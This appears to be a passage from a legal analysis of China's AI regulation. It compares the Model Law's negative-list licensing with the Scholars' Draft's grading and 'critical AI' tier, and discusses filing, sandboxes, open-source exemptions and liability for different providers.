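Suppose a chatbot answers most of the official test questions acceptably but fails a few. Under Article 3, an official could justify blocking the launch as prudent or allowing it on a promise of retraining as inclusive. The principle therefore gives the company nothing to rely on, and the record on platform regulation suggests that policy will determine the decision. *包容审慎监管的行政法理与中国实践*, a study of the principle in administrative law, finds that local authorities, working in a state committed to growth, often fail to balance inclusiveness and prudence.

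Liu Quan concedes that flexibility creates uncertainty and proposes procedural safeguards. Authorities should open their decisions to outside views, use trials, tolerate some errors by both companies and officials, and submit to stronger oversight. The Xihua University article proposes a similar framework with four mechanisms: clear duties, trials with tolerance for error, participation, and review and oversight. Clear duties are the most useful of these for filing. They would not determine the official's decision about the chatbot, but the company could at least read the standard before the test. *人工智能去风险原则下的分级治理* would add proportionality, the legal test that a restriction must not go further than its purpose requires. An official would then have to explain why a smaller step, such as blocking one function, was not enough.

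That article also recommends a regulatory sandbox, a supervised trial in which a company may test a product under relaxed rules. In filing, a sandbox would let the regulator allow a limited launch instead of choosing between refusal and full release. The regulator could restrict the trial by time, setting and type of user, give small firms easier access, and use the results to decide on wider release. A sandbox would fit well with Cheng's request for cheaper entry and testing for small firms.

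A sandbox would need its own rules on harm, since even a small trial has real users. It would also need a legal basis for exempting companies from filing. Without one, a company could have to complete the filing that the trial was meant to postpone, because a test version may count as a public service. A decision by the NPC or its Standing Committee could create this exemption, as could a clause in the AI law that China has yet to pass.

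## Two proposals: a negative list and a tier for critical AI

The Model Law and the Scholars' Draft would each change what a provider must do before and after launch. The Model Law, drafted by Zhou Hui's team, proposes a "negative list" (负面清单), a published list of AI activities that need a licence. The Scholars' Draft would sort AI into grades instead of using a negative list, and would attach special duties to the most important systems, which it calls critical AI (关键人工智能).

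*Artificial Intelligence Law of the People's Republic of China* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2024), the English translation of the Scholars' Draft, lists seven drafters. Six of them, including Zhang Linghan, Yang Jianjun, Cheng Ying and Zhao Jingwu, also wrote for the 2024 Beihang forum. Members of the same drafting team therefore differ in how much they emphasize safety and growth, which may help explain why the draft leaves its most contentious threshold blank.

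### The negative list, from version 1.0 to 3.0

Version 1.0 of the Model Law, the first version, was released in August 2023 and is available in English as DigiChina's *Artificial Intelligence Law, Model Law v. 1.0 (Expert Suggestion Draft)* (2023). Article 23 requires a permit for products and services on the negative list and a filing for everything else. A new National AI Office would write the list and update it periodically. The office would consider the AI's importance to the economy and society and the harm that could follow if someone attacked, tampered with or misused it.

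The permit is a true licence, which a company would need before developing or offering a listed product. The applicant must be a legal person established in China, with a Chinese citizen in charge, and must show that it has qualified staff, safety systems and funds. The office has 10 working days for a preliminary review and then 45 days to decide, which it can extend by 10. It must explain a refusal in writing. The permit expires, and its holder must reapply if technical improvements or new uses change the risk. Operating without one can cost a company up to 4% of its previous year's revenue.

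For unlisted services, the filing rules in version 1.0 are almost the same as the CAC's algorithm filing rules, with the same deadlines for filing and recording. But the draft omits the phrase about public opinion that triggers the CAC's requirement, and it defines a provider as including anyone who supplies AI commercially, even if only to other businesses. A company selling inspection software to factories would therefore have had to file for the first time, while the maker of an unlisted chatbot would have faced lighter requirements than it does now.

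Version 2.0, of April 2024, narrows the filing duty. According to Zhou's account in the Beihang forum, a service not on the negative list would file only after reaching a certain number of users, which Zhou does not specify, and officials would supervise it afterwards. Smaller unlisted services and developers who only do research would not have to file, but research and development on the negative list would still need a licence.

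Zhou prefers a list because it would tell companies in advance which activities need permission. AI changes quickly, and if the standards for grading its risks are unclear, companies can't tell what they will have to do and must spend more on compliance. Wang Jun, another drafter, made a similar point about version 1.0, arguing that "clear and specified obligations can significantly improve the business environment".

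The drafters came from 20 leading academies and universities and included government advisers on AI legislation, according to MLex's *Chinese experts suggest negative list system be included in proposed AI law* (2024). They released version 3.0 of their draft on 29 March 2025 at a forum run by a research association of the China Law Society, as Yang Xingfang (2025) reported in *智能向善的新解法* for Legal Daily.

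Zhou, Cao and colleagues keep the combination of licensing and filing based on a negative list in the multilingual edition of *The Model Artificial Intelligence Law (MAIL) v.3.0*. They add a "safe harbour" that limits the liability of generative AI providers, along with tax incentives and third-party evaluation to help small firms. They also propose regular checks on whether new and existing rules still suit the technology. These checks could help keep the negative list current, since it will quickly become outdated if the office updates it only occasionally.

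### Critical AI in the Scholars' Draft

Under Article 61 of the Scholars' Draft, the authorities grade AI by its importance to economic and social development and by the harm it could do to national security, the public interest or the rights of individuals and organisations. They must adjust the grading standards as the technology, the industry and the uses change. Article 50 then defines critical AI by three criteria:

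- AI used in critical information infrastructure;
- AI with a significant impact on personal rights and interests, such as life, freedom and dignity;
- foundation models (large general models on which other products are built) that reach a certain level of computing power, parameters and scale of use.

Statutes and administrative regulations may add further cases. The draft sets no figures for foundation models, and it is unclear whether a model must reach all three levels or only one. If it must reach all three, even the most capable model would start outside the critical tier, because a new model may have used enormous computing power but has no users yet.

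Under Article 53, a provider notified that its system has been designated as critical has seven working days to file through a national AI supervision platform. The authority then has thirty working days to record the filing or ask for more materials. The article does not mention refusal, so this is close to filing as the notification theory understands it. The state learns who runs a critical system and how to reach them.

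The duties that follow are the heavier burden. Developers and providers of critical AI must set up a security management body, name a responsible person, assess their risks at least once a year, disclose the risks they find and prepare an emergency plan. Officials may inspect and test the system at random. If critical AI harms someone, Article 85 makes the provider liable unless it proves it was not at fault, whereas a provider of other AI is liable only if it failed in its duties under the law.

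Article 95 exempts scientific research and free, open-source AI from the law. Han Xuzhi of the East China University of Political Science and Law, one of the drafters, defends both exemptions in the Beihang forum. Without the research exemption, Han argues, university laboratories would have to carry out risk assessments and meet data-quality duties for work that never becomes a product. Development intended to produce a product or service would remain covered. Han also argues that people who give away open-source models can't effectively control what others do with them, and that extra duties would damage the shared work the industry relies on.

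### Three providers under three sets of rules

A start-up might offer a public app that calls a filed model, a company might launch its own large model to the public, and a group might give away open weights, the numerical parameters that let others run a model themselves.

| Provider | Current practice | Model Law 2.0 | Scholars' Draft |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start-up calling a filed model | Registers its app | Licence if its activity is listed; otherwise files only above the user threshold | Assesses its own risks before launch; files if designated as critical |
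| Company launching its own large model | Completes large-model filing, including official tests, before launch | Licence before development if listed; otherwise files only above the user threshold | Assesses its own risks before launch; files if designated as critical |
| Group releasing free open weights | Probably nothing, unless it also runs a public service | Licence if listed; otherwise files only if it counts as a provider above the user threshold | Exempt |

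The start-up gains most from the reforms if its app is harmless. If the app instead tells people whether their symptoms need urgent treatment, it could count as having a significant impact on life under the Scholars' Draft, and the start-up could become a provider of critical AI however few users it has. Under the Model Law, the result depends on whether the office has put medical advice on the negative list. The start-up would also carry more of the legal risk under the Scholars' Draft. Article 90 places liability for unlawful uses of a foundation model first on whoever builds on it, and the model's provider shares liability only if it knew or should have known of the illegal activity and failed to act.

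If large models are on the negative list, the company with its own model would need a licence under that draft before starting development, although the current rules don't cover internal development. Under the Scholars' Draft, it could launch after a risk assessment, which it could carry out itself or commission from a third party and would have to keep for three years. Article 77 might also require it to report the results of regular safety assessments to the authorities. That article applies to developers of "general AI", which the draft defines as AI with broad cognitive capabilities that can be applied in several fields. Read literally, this definition covers most large chatbots, whether or not they are critical.

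The current rules fit open-weight models poorly. Article 2 of the Interim Measures covers only services offered to the public, and someone who only publishes weights provides a tool for generating content. The better reading is therefore that the measures do not apply until somebody runs the model as such a service. But the text does not mention open weights, so a cautious lawyer would want to check with the CAC.

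Version 1.0 of the Model Law had no exemption for open-source developers. In *Analyzing an Expert Proposal for China's Artificial Intelligence Law*, a forum that Graham Webster introduced, Qiheng Chen criticised the omission, noting that some of these developers are researchers without the means to meet continuing compliance duties. Version 2.0 partly addressed this criticism. Zhou describes special compliance guidelines, a preference for open-source products in government purchasing, and reduced liability under certain conditions for those who provide AI free and open-source. Developers would still need a licence if their model is listed. The user threshold is also hard to apply to open-source models, because a group that publishes weights may not know how many people use them.

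The Scholars' Draft is simpler for the group but creates a larger gap, because its exemption depends on how a developer releases a model rather than what the model can do. A free open model could exceed every threshold in Article 50 and still be exempt from the duties for critical AI. The exemption would help established companies such as DeepSeek as well as volunteers, since both release open models. Han's argument that developers can't control later uses is a good reason to limit their liability for those uses, but a weaker reason to excuse them from testing a very capable model before release, when they still have full control of it.

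The scope of the exemption is also unclear. Article 90 protects open-source foundation models from shared liability, which would be unnecessary if Article 95 had already exempted all of them from the law. Perhaps the drafters wanted Article 90 to cover open-source models that are not free. The draft also does not specify whether a company that publishes a model's weights and runs a chatbot on the same model would be exempt for both activities.

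### Who draws the line, and when

The tests behind the list and the grades are nearly the same, although Zhou calls the list clear and the grades unclear. The tests in Article 23 of Model Law 1.0 and Article 61 of the Scholars' Draft are both based on importance in economic and social development and potential harm to security, the public interest and private rights. The drafts differ mainly in who applies the test, when a company learns the result and what it must then do.

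Under the Model Law, one national office applies the test to categories of product and publishes the result. Article 73 of version 1.0 requires publication at least six months before the law takes effect, and Article 32 lets companies ask for clarification. The Scholars' Draft leaves supervision with the existing ministries, each in its own field, under a national coordination mechanism. The ministries publish grading guidelines and identify critical systems, and a provider's duty to file begins when it receives notice that its system is critical.

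A published list is therefore more predictable, if its entries are precise. Mingli Shi warned in Webster's forum that a long, broad or vague list could still hold back the technology, and said the draft gave no details or criteria for choosing entries. Article 23 does contain some criteria, but they are so general that they could justify listing almost any large model or almost none. Jason Zhou of Concordia AI, a Beijing-based AI safety consultancy, likewise thought the balance between innovation and safety would depend on what the list contained. He also noted that the draft did not explain how the list would relate to existing ethics reviews.

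The six-month rule addresses only part of this criticism. Companies would see the list before the law applied to them, but the legislature might well have to vote on the licensing system before anyone knew how many companies it covered. Putting an initial list in an annex to the law would solve this problem but would make the first entries harder to change.

The Scholars' Draft has the opposite weakness. A company could launch in good faith and learn months later that it needs a security department, an emergency plan and a defence against presumed fault. It would have seven working days to file, and the draft sets no transition period for the other requirements. However, authorities could respond to a dangerous new ability without waiting for the next edition of a list, which is an advantage with general-purpose models, whose uses nobody can fully predict. Xu and Zhang also favour adjusting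 the rules by scenario, to avoid controlling AI too much or too little.

Dividing the work among ministries adds to the uncertainty. In the Beihang forum, Cheng Ying, one of the drafters, cites a British white paper's point that a general model does not fit within any one regulator's remit. Under the Scholars' Draft, a health ministry and an industry ministry could reach different conclusions about the same model, and the coordination mechanism would have to resolve the disagreement. A single office would avoid this only if it had real authority. Shi argues that an AI office would need explicit powers and that existing regulators would have to give up some of theirs, citing the Personal Information Protection Law, which gave the CAC a coordinating role but left supervision split among several agencies.

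### A licence for a few or filing for many

Licensing may not be much more burdensome than filing, since large-model filing already involves official tests before launch. If the Model Law's 45 days are calendar days, a permit decision would take about ten weeks at most, including the preliminary review and the extension. Beijing officials say filing now takes two months on average. Applicants would also get written reasons for a refusal, and a statute would provide the legal basis that the current procedure arguably lacks.

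Licensing has other disadvantages. Companies need a permit to develop a model as well as to release it, and only those with a Chinese citizen in charge can get one. They may also have to renew the permit when the model improves. Developers now update their models so often that a strict reading of the renewal rule could leave a company covered by the negative list applying almost constantly. The office would need to specify how large a change in risk requires renewal.

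The Model Law's text allows either a short list or a long one, and the total burden depends on which the office chooses. If it listed only a few of the most capable models, most services now on file would no longer face official testing, and many would not have to file anything. If it listed every large model offered to the public, the law would turn the present system into formal licensing and extend it back to research and development.

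Wang, Zhu and colleagues, in *Artificial Intelligence "Law(s)" in China*, describe the Model Law as centralised and precautionary, and the Scholars' Draft as flexible and more favourable to innovation. At least four of the five authors are also listed as creators of Model Law 3.0, so this is not a rival group's description. It fits the Model Law's licensing half well but the other half less well, because version 2.0 would let a small service that is not on the negative list launch without filing, and would require even a large one to file only after launch. The Scholars' Draft requires less before launch but more afterwards, and its presumption of fault could cost a provider of critical AI far more than any filing.

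Either law might also leave the current procedures in place. Article 39 of Model Law 1.0 requires developers and providers to conduct security evaluations "in accordance with relevant national regulations", nearly the same wording that is now the basis for the assessment under Article 17. Article 52 adds a security review, with no appeal, for AI that may affect national security, whether or not it is on the list. The Scholars' Draft preserves other filings that "laws and regulations" require. That phrase normally refers to statutes and formal regulations, so a departmental rule such as the Interim Measures might not qualify, but the draft leaves this unclear. Hunter Dorwart of the law firm Bird & Bird warned in 2023 that overlapping filings and security assessments would make compliance harder. To reduce the burden, a new law would have to name the procedures it replaces, and the CAC would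 have to stop using them.

### How comprehensive a law?

In the Beihang forum, Zhou argued for a full law because the existing rules rank too low and are too limited in scope and in the tools they give regulators. The release of version 3.0 shows that Zhou's team still wanted one in 2025. In June that year, representatives from the National People's Congress also proposed an AI law, which would classify risks and set out duties across the life of a system, according to the law firm HSF Kramer. Zhang Linghan had likewise called in 2024 for a more systematic approach to AI legislation, built around both development and safety.

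Others close to the drafts are more cautious about how much one law can do. Wang and colleagues argue for legislating in phases, starting with local trials and sector-specific rules, then turning what works into national standards. Zheng Zhifeng, a co-drafter of the Scholars' Draft, expects an AI law to be "coarse rather than fine" and thinks it should leave questions open where there is no agreement yet.

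The government has so far taken what Legal 500 describes as a "small-incision" approach, in which regulators write separate rules for each new technology or use. A 2025 amendment to the Cybersecurity Law put AI governance into a statute for the first time. It added a general article on supporting innovation and strengthening ethics and safety supervision, but no detailed compliance duties.

A law with little detail could still give filing a firmer legal basis. But if it left the contents of the negative list or the threshold for critical AI to later rules, as both drafts do, officials would decide which companies needed permission and which only had to report.
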